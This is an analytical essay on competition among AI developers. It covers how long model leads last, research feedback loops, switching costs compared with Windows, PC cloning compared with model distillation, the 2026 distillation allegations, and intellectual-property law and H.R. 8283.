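Christensen's mechanism would work against today's leaders only if they neglected customers who prefer a cheaper, weaker model, and a newcomer won those customers and then improved its model. The leaders don't seem to be neglecting them. OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol alongside Astra, and reports that Sol comes within half a point of Astra on a coding test at about a fifth of the cost.

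Stratechery's *Paradigm Shifts and the Winner's Curse* uses the history of phones to argue that success in one era can become a handicap in the next. Microsoft believed it could extend Windows to mobile devices, but touchscreen phones had so little in common with personal computers that everyone had to start from scratch. Microsoft also delayed Office for the iPhone until it had finished a Windows version. Nokia could have used its excellent supply chain to sell Android phones, but it tried to keep its own operating system and later adopted Microsoft's, while Samsung copied what worked.

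The essay describes a similar risk for Apple and Amazon. Both expect language models to become commodities, which would suit their existing businesses. Apple would supply AI through the iPhone, and Amazon would sell it as one more cloud service. But if AI systems start doing whole jobs without human help, customers may care much more about performance than cost.

The phone cases are a selective sample. Google had already won web search when it made Android the main alternative to the iPhone, and its Gemini models later reached the top of the ECI twice. Microsoft recovered under a new chief executive. Past success seems to hurt a firm most when it shapes the new product to protect the old one. OpenAI could make that mistake if the next important use of AI competed with ChatGPT, but it has not yet faced a change as large as the one from computers to phones.

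### A lead that speeds up research

Korinek and Vipra describe a feedback loop in which a developer's best internal model speeds up work on the next one. Earlier industries offer only a weak precedent for this. Chip designers have long used computers to design faster chips, but their rivals could buy the same computers.

Developers' own measures suggest that AI now does much of the routine work. Anthropic says that its engineers write over 90 percent of the code changes they merge with Claude's help, according to Moise (2026), in *Anthropic lansează Claude Fable 5.2*. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up the development of new AI, as InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports. Neither measure shows how much faster the research goes. If AI speeds up a share s of the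 work by a factor of k, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If coding takes 40 percent of the time needed to develop a model and AI makes coding ten times faster, the whole project goes only about 1.6 times faster, because the experiments and decisions take as long as before.

According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR estimates that internal models roughly double Anthropic's overall rate of AI progress, though many uncertainties remain.

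If the pace of progress had doubled across the frontier for some time, the ECI should show it. Epoch AI instead finds that the top score rose in a straight line, by about 14 points a year, from September 2024 into the summer of 2026. Fable 5.2 could be the first sign of a doubling. Its score of 174 is 11.5 points above Fable 5's score from five months earlier, a rate of about 27 points a year. But the two scores come from different editions of the index, and Globaia warns that new editions can shift earlier scores by a few points. It also leaves open whether the jump is a one-off.

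Even a real doubling of pace helps the leader only if its rivals don't double theirs too. Suppose two developers both improve by 14 points a year, and one is 3 points ahead. The follower needs about 11 weeks to reach the leader's current level. If only the leader doubles its pace, it will be 17 points ahead after a year, and the follower will be more than a year behind. If both double their pace, the gap stays at 3 points, but faster research shortens the lead to less than six weeks.

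Rivals can get some of the benefit of the leader's models by buying access to them. OpenAI says many of its employees use GPT-6.2 Sol as their default model, and Sol is sold to the public. The leader's private advantage comes from models it hasn't released and from whatever it has learned about using them for research.

The feedback also has to be strong enough to sustain itself. If each new model makes researchers 20 percent more productive, but the next model takes 20 percent more research, the pace of progress doesn't change. The leader can keep widening its lead only if its researchers' productivity rises faster than the difficulty of the work and faster than its rivals' productivity.

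### Unreleased models

Public rankings date a model from its release, which can come long after the developer has it working. Epoch AI lists o3 as published on 20 December 2024 but released on 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the top score during that interval and held it until o3 came out. Google had the best model customers could use, but OpenAI may have had a better one throughout. However, the version of o3 that OpenAI released in April may have been stronger than the one it announced in December.

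OpenAI's quick recovery after Gemini 3 also suggests that it already had work under way that outsiders couldn't see. Storyboard18 describes an urgent push in December 2025, when OpenAI paused other projects and sped up GPT-5.2. OpenAI released the model 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. A developer is unlikely to be able to build a frontier model from scratch in that time, so much of the work was probably complete before Google took the lead.

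Anthropic keeps some versions of its models from the public. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the restrictions on high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests, and only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use it. Denar.mk reports that selected partners also had Fable 5.2 for some time before its launch. According to Mediasat, an earlier research version of Claude took 11 days to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check, and Fable 5.2 took 30 hours.

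A developer that holds a model back for safety testing or its own research may be further ahead than the rankings indicate. Its rivals may be holding models back too, so outsiders can't tell from the public record who leads in private or by how much. The record understates private leads most when one developer delays its releases longer than the others do.

The evidence so far does not support the inference that leading AI companies will be displaced quickly because their models are. OpenAI's models after GPT-4 lasted weeks or a few months at the top, while the company stayed at or near the top for more than three years. Historically, a shift in demand toward a different kind of product is a better reason to expect a leader to fall, and frequent releases are not a sign of such a shift.

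## Compatibility and switching costs

A customer may stay with an AI developer even after a rival overtakes it, if changing models is difficult enough. Microsoft had many such customers in the 1990s, and people who call AI models the new operating system expect model developers to have them too. They reason that the operating system market tipped to one or two suppliers, meaning that the leader's size drew in most of the remaining customers. Companies now build products on models much as they once wrote programs for Windows, so people who make this analogy think the market for models should tip as well.

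### Why operating systems tipped

A program written for Windows would not run on a Macintosh. It relied on Windows to open files, draw menus and send pages to the printer, and Apple's system had different commands for all of these. To sell the program to Macintosh users, a developer had to rewrite much of it.

In the American antitrust case against Microsoft, the court found that developers wrote first for the operating system with the most users, and adapted a program for other systems only if the extra sales would cover the cost. It also found that the adapted versions often cost considerably more than the originals (U.S. Department of Justice, 2006). Computer buyers therefore had good reason to prefer Windows, and each one who chose it gave developers another reason to write for it first. Microsoft's market share was above 80 percent even with Apple's computers included.

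This attraction between users and developers is an indirect network effect. Each new Windows user did little for the others directly but helped attract complements, the programs that made Windows worth having. In a telephone network, the effect is direct. A switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or function by changing supplier, and it doesn't depend on other customers. Moving a bank account, for example, means redirecting a salary and every regular bill, which takes the same work however many customers the bank has.

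Network effects can push a market toward a single product because they influence people who haven't bought anything yet, whereas switching costs hold only existing customers. Many banks can therefore coexist for decades, each keeping customers who find it too much trouble to switch. User data gives models a weak network effect at most, and an indirect network effect would require products that work only with the leading model.

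### Replacing the model in a working product

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues small refunds. The shop wants to replace the model behind it.

The request format is the easiest part to switch. The shop's software sends text and a few settings over the internet and receives text back. The details differ between developers, but many accept requests in OpenAI's format, so switching may require little more than a new web address, access key and model name.

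A shop's prompt contains its standing instructions, such as never to promise a delivery date. The prompt is in plain English, so any model can use it, whereas a Macintosh could not run a Windows program. But models follow the same instructions differently. A sentence that stopped one model from giving long answers may make another model's answers too short.

Tool definitions describe the actions a model can request. The definition of a refund tool might include a name, a sentence on when to use it, and fields for the order number and amount. Converting definitions for a new model is usually simple, but the new model may issue a refund where the old one would have asked the customer a question first.

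Fine-tuning, or further training on a customer's own examples, is harder to transfer to another model than a prompt is. With a closed model, the developer keeps the tuned parameters, so a customer who switches can take only its examples and must pay to train again. *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a survey by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that fine-tuning had become less important to large companies. Newer models often did as well with a good prompt.

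The shop then has to find out what else has changed. Its other software may depend on undocumented behaviour, such as whether the old model put the day or the month first. The shop can evaluate the new model by running a few hundred past emails through it and checking the results. It can reuse these tests with any model, so good evaluations make switching cheaper, though someone still has to fix the failures.

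Small differences between models matter more when an assistant works through many steps. If each step of a 20-step task independently succeeds 99 percent of the time, the whole task succeeds about 82 percent of the time. At 97 percent per step, that falls to about 54 percent. One executive told Wang and colleagues that all of the company's prompts were tuned for OpenAI, with pages of instructions for its agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), and that changing models could take a lot of engineering time.

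The shop would face some of this work even if it stayed with the same developer. Developers retire old models, and the replacements can behave differently too, whereas Windows usually kept running old programs after an upgrade. An AI developer's protection from rivals is therefore only the extra work of switching compared with upgrading.

### Routing services and the Model Context Protocol

Routing services handle most of the work of changing request formats. OpenRouter, the leading one, provides a single interface to hundreds of models. Customers can choose a different model for each request and name a backup in case it fails. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenRouter adds a 5.5 percent fee when customers buy credits. A company that buys $10,000 of credits a month therefore pays $550 a month to be able to switch models easily,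 plus the cost of testing any model it wants to use.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does a similar job for tools. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. A small program called an MCP server connects to a business system, such as accounting software, and lists the actions available and the information each one needs. An AI application passes this list to its model. When the model requests an action, such as looking up an invoice, the server carries it out and returns the result.

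Without a shared protocol, connecting 5 AI applications to 20 business systems could take 100 separate connectors (5 × 20). With MCP, it takes one piece of software for each application and one for each system, or 25 in all. A company that writes an MCP server for use with Claude can also use it with ChatGPT, whereas a company that wrote a Windows program still had most of the work to do to make it run on Apple computers. MCP removes much of the incompatibility that would otherwise produce an indirect network effect, although models can still differ in how well they use tools.

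### Where new business goes

Menlo Ventures (2025), an investor in Anthropic and OpenRouter, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at startups and large companies in mid-2025. Only 11 percent had switched vendors in the previous year. Another 66 percent had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor, and 23 percent hadn't changed models. Yet Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of business usage had fallen from 50 percent at the end of 2023 to 25 percent, behind Anthropic's 32 percent.

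Both findings can be true because usage was growing quickly. If total usage quadruples while OpenAI's customers stay and double their own usage, OpenAI's share falls from 50 to 25 percent. Switching costs would explain why so few customers left. But a strong network effect should also have brought most of the new business to OpenAI, and most of it went to other providers.

The lead changed even faster on OpenRouter, where Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in 2025. None of the ten most-used models that December had existed in February. Different suppliers led in different kinds of work, such as programming or translation, so usage was more concentrated within particular kinds of work than across the whole service. Windows users, by contrast, usually did different kinds of work, such as writing letters and keeping accounts,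 on the same system.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. Most are app developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) reports that only 6.4 percent of businesses that buy AI used routing platforms. Ramp manages companies' expenses, so its records show which AI suppliers they pay.

Even on OpenRouter, where swapping models is easy, customers don't switch freely between them. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, usage of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as usage of the new model rose, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* describes it as surprising that older models often kept users, and suggests that testing might be expensive or that customers had built applications around a particular model. The old models may also have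 suited some customers better.

A large enough price difference seems to overcome these obstacles. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites research that put closed models at about 80 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in mid-2025, when they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models cost $0.23. By July 2026, closed models from the four leading American laboratories had 23 percent. The two figures don't cover exactly the same models. The laboratories' absolute usage was also still growing, so this may be another case of new work going to other models.

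### Using several models

Surveys suggest that most large companies use several models. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026) surveyed executives at 100 of the world's largest companies for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI. In *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, they report that 81 percent used three or more model families, up from 68 percent less than a year earlier. But the sample wasn't random, and the figure includes models that companies were only testing. Dataiku, which sells software for working with several models, polled 600 chief information officers and found that 81 percent expected to rely on at least two providers in 2026.

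Demirer and colleagues, however, found in data from Microsoft's Azure cloud that more than half of firms used only one model in any given month. Among firms that used several in June 2025, most gave one model over 90 percent of their usage, which the economists interpret as experimentation. Fradkin (2025) had earlier found in *Demand for LLMs* that apps on OpenRouter commonly used several models at once.

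The Azure figures count models, mostly OpenAI's, on only one cloud. A firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using several, while a firm that used one model on Azure and bought Claude from Amazon would count as using one. The figures are good evidence that many companies rely mainly on one model for their work on Azure, but they don't measure how many suppliers a company has.

Individuals also use several assistants. Of the 237 people in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey with a tech-savvy sample, 82 percent used at least two. Among the 45 Claude users in one comparison, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement.

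Payment data can show whether businesses are adding a supplier or replacing one. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reported that 79 percent of Anthropic's business customers also paid OpenAI, and concluded that companies were adding Anthropic rather than switching to it. About 4 percent of each developer's customers cancelled every month. At that rate, 39 percent would leave within a year, a high share if leaving is hard, though some of those customers were probably only trying the product.

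Three months later, Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported that 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had switched from another vendor. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion, unless "switched" includes businesses that kept paying their old vendor. It also reported that 52 percent of businesses that paid either developer paid both. If that figure applies to April, Ramp's adoption rates imply the following changes:

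| Share of all businesses in Ramp's data | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid only OpenAI | 20% | 9% |
| Paid both | 16% | 23% |
| Paid only Anthropic | 4% | 12% |

The share of businesses paying OpenAI fell by almost 4 points, so some must have dropped it, but the share paying both OpenAI and Anthropic grew by 7 points. By August, Anthropic had reached 43.8 percent and OpenAI had recovered to 39.8 percent. If the market had been tipping to Anthropic, OpenAI should have kept losing customers. But Ramp's index counts paying companies without measuring how much they spend or use, and its data come mostly from the United States (The Decoder, 2026).

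### Lock-in above the model

Developers may still tie customers to the products they sell on top of their models. A chat assistant that remembers a person's projects and preferences becomes harder to replace. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that this history is hard to transfer between providers. Programmers who use Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex build up settings and habits around that tool. According to Ramp, Anthropic also stopped letting Claude subscriptions cover use in other companies' tools, which gives subscribers another reason to use Anthropic's own.

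At large companies, security and legal staff also have to approve a new supplier, and the company may lose a discount that covers several products if it drops one of them. In the 2026 survey by Wang and colleagues, 65 percent of companies preferred AI products from established suppliers when these were available, citing trust, integration with existing systems and simpler purchasing.

Switching costs can make a large difference to otherwise similar customers. If a retailer and a wholesaler each spend $20,000 a month on the same model, and a rival offers equal quality for 30 percent less, each could save $6,000 a month by switching.

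The retailer uses the model's bare interface to turn product specifications into catalogue entries. To switch models, it has to change the model name, run some old specifications through the new model and adjust the prompt. If this costs $12,000 in staff time, the savings cover it in two months.

The wholesaler has agents that match invoices to orders, update the accounts and prepare payments. New agents would need their own logins and spending limits, and the wholesaler's security staff and auditors would have to approve them. Accountants would probably run both systems through at least one month-end and investigate every difference. The old agents may also have stored useful details, such as which supplier always splits its bills in two. If replacing them costs $300,000, the saving from a cheaper model would take 50 months to cover it, and several model generations will have passed by then.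 A lower price alone would not win this customer, but a much better model might.

The wholesaler's dependence doesn't necessarily benefit the model developer. If it bought the agents from OpenAI, it is tied to OpenAI. If it built them itself, connected them through MCP and kept their records in its own database, it can replace the model and keep most of the rest. If it bought them from an accounting software company, that company can change the model, and the wholesaler is tied to the software company instead.

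A new business choosing its first AI bookkeeper has none of these switching costs, and it loses little by picking a different supplier from the one the wholesaler uses. In the 1990s, a new business had good reason to choose Windows because the accounting programs it needed ran on it. The same could happen with agents if independent developers wrote add-ons that worked only on the most popular agent platform, but MCP makes this less likely.

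The operating-system analogy therefore gives no good reason to expect the market for models to tip toward one developer, because models largely lack the incompatibility that tied Windows users and software developers together. Customers do face switching costs, as they did with operating systems, and these are likely to grow as companies give agents more of their work. They could let several AI developers keep their existing customers for years while still competing for new ones.

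## PC clones and model distillation

People who owned an IBM personal computer faced switching costs too, until clones removed most of them. A clone ran the same programs, so a customer could leave IBM and keep everything else. Some forecasters expect distillation to do the same to the leading AI developers:

1. IBM lost control of the personal computer after rivals copied the one part it had kept for itself.
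2. Distillation lets a rival copy what a frontier model can do.
3. So followers will copy the leading models and take the profit.

### How rivals copied the IBM PC

IBM released its PC in August 1981 after about a year's work. To save time, it bought the processor from Intel and the operating system from Microsoft, which kept the right to sell the same system to other manufacturers. A rival could therefore buy almost everything in the machine. The exception was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a program stored in a chip on the main circuit board. It started the computer and gave other programs a standard way to use the keyboard, screen and disks.

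Software for the IBM PC depended on dozens of numbered calls to the BIOS, and a clone had to handle each one as IBM's machine did. A program that needed the next keystroke, for example, made one of these calls and found the character in a particular processor register.

IBM had printed the whole BIOS in a technical manual, so anyone could read it, but IBM held the copyright. *Apple v. Franklin* showed that copyright could protect this kind of code. Franklin sold a computer that ran Apple II programs. It admitted copying Apple's operating system code, but argued that copyright didn't cover code that operates a machine or code stored in a chip. A federal appeals court rejected both arguments in 1983, and treated Franklin's wish to be compatible as a commercial aim with no bearing on whether Apple's code was protected. In 1984, IBM sued two clone makers, Corona and Eagle, over their BIOS code.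 Both settled and agreed to replace it.

Compaq had taken a slower route, clean-room reverse engineering. Copyright covers the code a programmer writes but not the function it performs, so Compaq needed code that did the same job without copying IBM's. One group of engineers studied the IBM BIOS and wrote a specification of what it did. For the keyboard call, the specification would give the number a program supplies and where the character is returned, but none of IBM's code. Programmers who had never seen IBM's version then wrote a new BIOS from the specification. Testers ran popular software on it and described each failure only by what the BIOS did wrong, so the programmers could fix it without looking at the original. Written records of the process would help Compaq in court if IBM sued.

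Compaq reportedly spent about $1 million on its BIOS, and sold $111 million worth of computers in 1983, its first year on the market. Phoenix Technologies repeated the clean-room work and from 1984 licensed the result to any manufacturer that wanted it. After that, a small company could build a compatible computer entirely from parts it could buy.

Clones gave buyers lower prices and software companies a larger market. Most clone makers earned little on each machine because they competed with dozens of others selling nearly the same thing. Microsoft and Intel did best, since almost every clone needed products from both. IBM tried to regain control in 1987 with a new design that rivals would have to license, but most of the industry stayed with the old one. IBM eventually sold its PC business to Lenovo.

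The history of PC clones therefore supports only half of the forecast. Cloning broke IBM's hold on the market, but most of the profit went to the suppliers of parts that every clone needed rather than to the clone makers.

### How distillation works

Suppose a developer has a model that writes fluently but is poor at fixing software bugs. The developer can improve this model, called the student, by training it on the outputs of a stronger model, called the teacher.

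The developer begins with prompts that cover the skill it wants the student to learn. It might gather several hundred thousand bugs from public code and ask the teacher to fix each one. It saves the answers and, where it can get them, the reasoning traces, which are the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. For hard problems, a trace is more useful than the answer alone because it gives the student a method to use on other problems. This is one reason many developers hide the full trace from customers.

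The next job is filtering. The developer runs each repaired program through tests and throws away the failures, along with duplicates and refusals. Training then adjusts the student's parameters to make the teacher's answers more likely. In the usual method, the quantity to reduce is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t in the teacher's answer, and p is the probability that the student gives to that token after the ones before it. If the student gives the teacher's next token a probability of 10 percent, that token adds 2.3 to the total. Once the probability rises to 50 percent, it adds only 0.7.

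A company that distils its own model can see the probability the teacher model gave to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the token it chose. An outsider therefore tends to need more examples to teach its own model the same thing.

A student trained only by imitation recovers poorly from mistakes its teacher would not have made, because the examples rarely show how. Developers usually continue with reinforcement learning, in which the student learns from its own attempts and can in principle overtake its teacher. The teacher can help at this stage too. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes rivals using Claude to produce tasks for reinforcement learning and to grade another model's answers.

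*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) describes small open models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70 percent of the models' answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. But the models improved little or not at all on tests of factual knowledge and other skills that the training examples didn't cover. They had mostly picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style.

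DeepSeek had better results in 2025, when it used about 800,000 examples, most of them from its R1 reasoning model, to train smaller models. One of these, with 32 billion parameters, solved 73 percent of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same starting model solved 47 percent when DeepSeek trained it with extensive reinforcement learning and no teacher. DeepSeek still thought that going beyond the current frontier would probably take stronger starting models and more reinforcement learning.

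The two results differ partly because of the task. A method for solving one algebra problem applies to thousands of others, whereas knowing the capital of Mongolia doesn't help with the capital of Chad. Distillation suits skills that a few hundred thousand examples can cover, including much of the coding and tool use that businesses now pay for. It doesn't give the student the teacher's parameters, the research behind them or the computers that run them.

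### The allegations of 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and Claude's answer.

| Laboratory | Exchanges alleged | What the prompts sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and censorship-safe replies to political questions |
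| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision and control of a computer |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use in tasks with many steps |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It says the laboratories bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It attributed the traffic to them using network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, nearly half of the campaign's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

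OpenAI separately told a House committee that month that DeepSeek employees had got around its access restrictions to collect outputs, according to Just Security. None of the three laboratories that Anthropic named had replied publicly when TechInformed covered Anthropic's claims.

Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, gave much larger numbers. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists at least seven accused laboratories. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek in two weeks of July. It also alleged that Moonshot had passed nearly 300,000 customer requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's work. Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests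 Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. China's Commerce Ministry had recently said that accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis", and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese AI companies.

The volume of suspicious traffic is probably the best supported of these claims, because Anthropic can count requests to its own systems. Linking the accounts to a particular company requires inference from evidence that Anthropic describes but hasn't released in full. Resellers also mixed these requests with those of ordinary customers, which makes it harder to tell how many exchanges were for training. Anthropic can't observe what MiniMax did with the answers, or how good MiniMax's model would have been without them.

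Anthropic goes further and says that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has a commercial interest in this claim, since these rivals undercut its prices, and it uses the claim to defend export controls on chips. The Chinese laboratories have an equally strong interest in denying it.

The February figures can support either side. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they totaled 300 million tokens, about 0.002 percent of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek trained V3 on. That is far too little to account for the model's general knowledge. But 150,000 is almost a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach its small models to reason, and MiniMax's alleged 13 million exchanges are 16 times the number of those examples. Those amounts could make a large difference to particular skills.

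### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot presented Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that the model has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several benchmarks at a much lower price, but trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Within a week, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that Moonshot had distilled Fable to build it (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). He cited US government information and said Moonshot had an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

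Users had already shared a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, published a statistical analysis in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This is good evidence that K3's training data included Claude's outputs, but it doesn't show how they got there. The web contains a lot of text written by Claude, which a developer can pick up without opening an account. The name "Claude" also doesn't show whether the outputs came from Fable or from Anthropic's older models.

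Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture. Researchers consulted for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence for distillation, and some noted the model's technical innovations.

The dates make the strongest version of the accusation hard to believe. Fable 5 had been public for only about five weeks when Moonshot presented K3, and a developer could hardly have planned and trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model in that time. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers to improve K3 in the last stage of training, and it could also have used older Claude models over a longer period. Either would be consistent with Anthropic's February and September claims. But K3 must also have had a strong base model, which Moonshot could not have got from a few million answers.

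### Copying an interface and copying an ability

Compaq cloned the IBM PC by copying an interface. Its BIOS had to accept the same calls as IBM's and return the same results, and the work was finished when IBM's software ran on it. Distillation copies a model's behaviour, and no comparable test shows when the copy is complete. A student model may match its teacher on most coding tasks and fail at the rest, and the developer may not find out which tasks it fails until customers complain.

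Cloning a BIOS also had a different purpose from distilling a model. Customers wanted a compatible BIOS because they owned programs that required one, and a better BIOS that broke those programs would have been worthless. Customers don't need a model to behave exactly as Claude does. Routing services and shared protocols already make it fairly easy to substitute one model for another, so a distiller wants ability and would gladly accept a model that behaves differently and works better.

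Once Phoenix had a working BIOS, it no longer needed IBM's. A distilled model also keeps working if its developer loses access to the teacher, but it soon falls behind, and the next model needs fresh examples from a stronger teacher or more original research. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November 2026 based on unnamed sources, gives some evidence of this dependence. Better safeguards at American companies had reportedly helped to delay GLM-5.5, the next flagship from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and slowed work at Moonshot, which had begun to distil models from Google and Meta instead.

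If those sources are right that losing distillation causes delays, it matters more than the sceptics allow. But Moonshot's switch to different teacher models suggests that one developer can't stop the practice alone. Z.ai, meanwhile, released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as much larger ones.

Thirteen million answers would cost about $390,000, assuming 2,000 tokens each and a price of $15 per million tokens. That is less than Compaq reportedly spent on its BIOS, though long coding sessions would cost more. A clone maker could buy the rest of the computer from Intel, Microsoft and other suppliers, but a distiller that wants a frontier model still has to train a large base model and find the chips to do it, which costs more than the answers. A company that starts from somebody else's open-weight model avoids much of that cost, and is the closest equivalent to a clone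 maker with a licensed BIOS.

Copying a BIOS didn't remove any protection for the public, because the BIOS had none. Anthropic argues that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with bioweapons or cyberattacks. This is plausible because some safeguards are separate programs that screen requests on the developer's own computers, and training on the model's answers can't copy them. A student model could learn to refuse dangerous requests from examples of refusals, but a distiller looking for useful answers would tend to filter those examples out. The new developer can still add safeguards of its own.

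### What the law protects

Courts were more lenient toward copying in the reverse-engineering cases that followed *Apple v. Franklin*. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the game company Accolade had copied and decoded Sega's software to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. An appeals court held that this was fair use because Accolade had a legitimate reason and no other way to access the functional parts that copyright didn't cover. The same court reached a similar result in *Sony v. Connectix* (2000). Connectix had repeatedly copied the PlayStation's BIOS while developing software to play PlayStation games on a Macintosh, but the finished product contained none of Sony's code.

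Google copied about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming language that Oracle had acquired, into its Android phone software so that programmers who knew Java could write Android apps. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that this was fair use, without deciding whether copyright protected the lines.

These decisions favoured copying that helped people make new products or reuse skills they already had. A laboratory that distils Claude to build a direct substitute would have a weaker claim to fair use. It may not need a fair use defence, though, because American copyright requires a human author. Copyright probably doesn't protect text that Claude writes without a person's creative contribution, and if a person did contribute enough, that person would own the rights. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the outputs to their customers. As Johnson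 notes, the ownership of data in AI systems is fraught, and the American developers are themselves in disputes with writers and publishers whose work they used for training.

Trade-secret law is more promising for the developers. The federal statute allows people to discover a secret by reverse engineering but not by misrepresentation. A laboratory that studied Claude through an honest account would therefore have a good defence, much stronger than that of one that used thousands of false identities. Identifying the secret is harder, because Anthropic sells Claude's answers to the public. An appeals court dealt with a similar problem in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), after a rival's software had collected millions of insurance quotes from a public website. The court held that taking so many quotes could misappropriate the secret database behind them, even though each quote was public. A developer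 could make the same argument about millions of answers, and a stronger one about reasoning traces that it hides.

Breach of contract is the simplest claim. Anthropic says the laboratories violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and the reseller may have opened the account. Even a developer that won in an American court could have trouble collecting damages from a company whose assets are in China. 何 (2026) reports in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* that the White House, in a memorandum, judged the existing laws on trade secrets and computer fraud inadequate for distillation on this scale.

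### The chip protection act of 1984

Congress dealt with a closer parallel to distillation, the copying of chip layouts, while clone makers were still working on the BIOS. Chip companies complained that competitors could photograph a chip layer by layer and reproduce its layout for a small fraction of the original design cost. Copyright was a poor fit because a chip's layout is functional, and few layouts were inventive enough to patent.

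The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 created a ten-year right for these layouts, which the statute calls mask works. A competitor may still copy a layout to study it and use what it learns in its own original layout. Congress wanted to stop cheap duplication while letting engineers learn from each other's chips.

Legitimate reverse engineering can be hard to distinguish from copying. In *Brooktree v. AMD* (1992), AMD produced a long record of its own design work as proof of legitimate reverse engineering. But its engineers had struggled with other arrangements until they looked again at Brooktree's chip and adopted the same ten-transistor memory cell. The jury found that AMD had copied, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

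A similar right for models might let anyone query a model to test it, study it or publish findings about it, but bar competitors for a limited time from training on its outputs in bulk. Ten years would be far too long for a product that may lead for seven weeks. Copying would also be harder to prove than it was for chips. An expert can compare two chip layouts under a microscope, but a student model's parameters don't resemble its teacher's, even when all its training on a subject came from distillation. Courts would have to rely on account records and on oddities such as K3's use of the name Claude.

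### H.R. 8283

The main proposal in Congress would instead have the government identify foreign entities that carry out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the bill, H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, in the House on 15 April. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, the government would publish the entities' names and could impose financial sanctions on them or add them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology.

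The bill as introduced defines an attack as the unauthorised extraction of a model's capabilities to build or improve another model. The extraction must also involve bypassing access controls, using false credentials, or breaking terms that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials could infer the purpose from the pattern of requests, such as their volume, focus on a particular skill, or timing relative to a rival's development schedule.

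Critics cited by 何 object that terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and can change at any time. They want sanctions to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against each company it names. The contrast with the 1984 act supports their first objection. In that act, Congress itself decided what a competitor could learn from a chip, whereas H.R. 8283 would leave much of the equivalent decision about an AI model to the company that owns it. The bill has no general exception for reverse engineering and no date on which protection ends.

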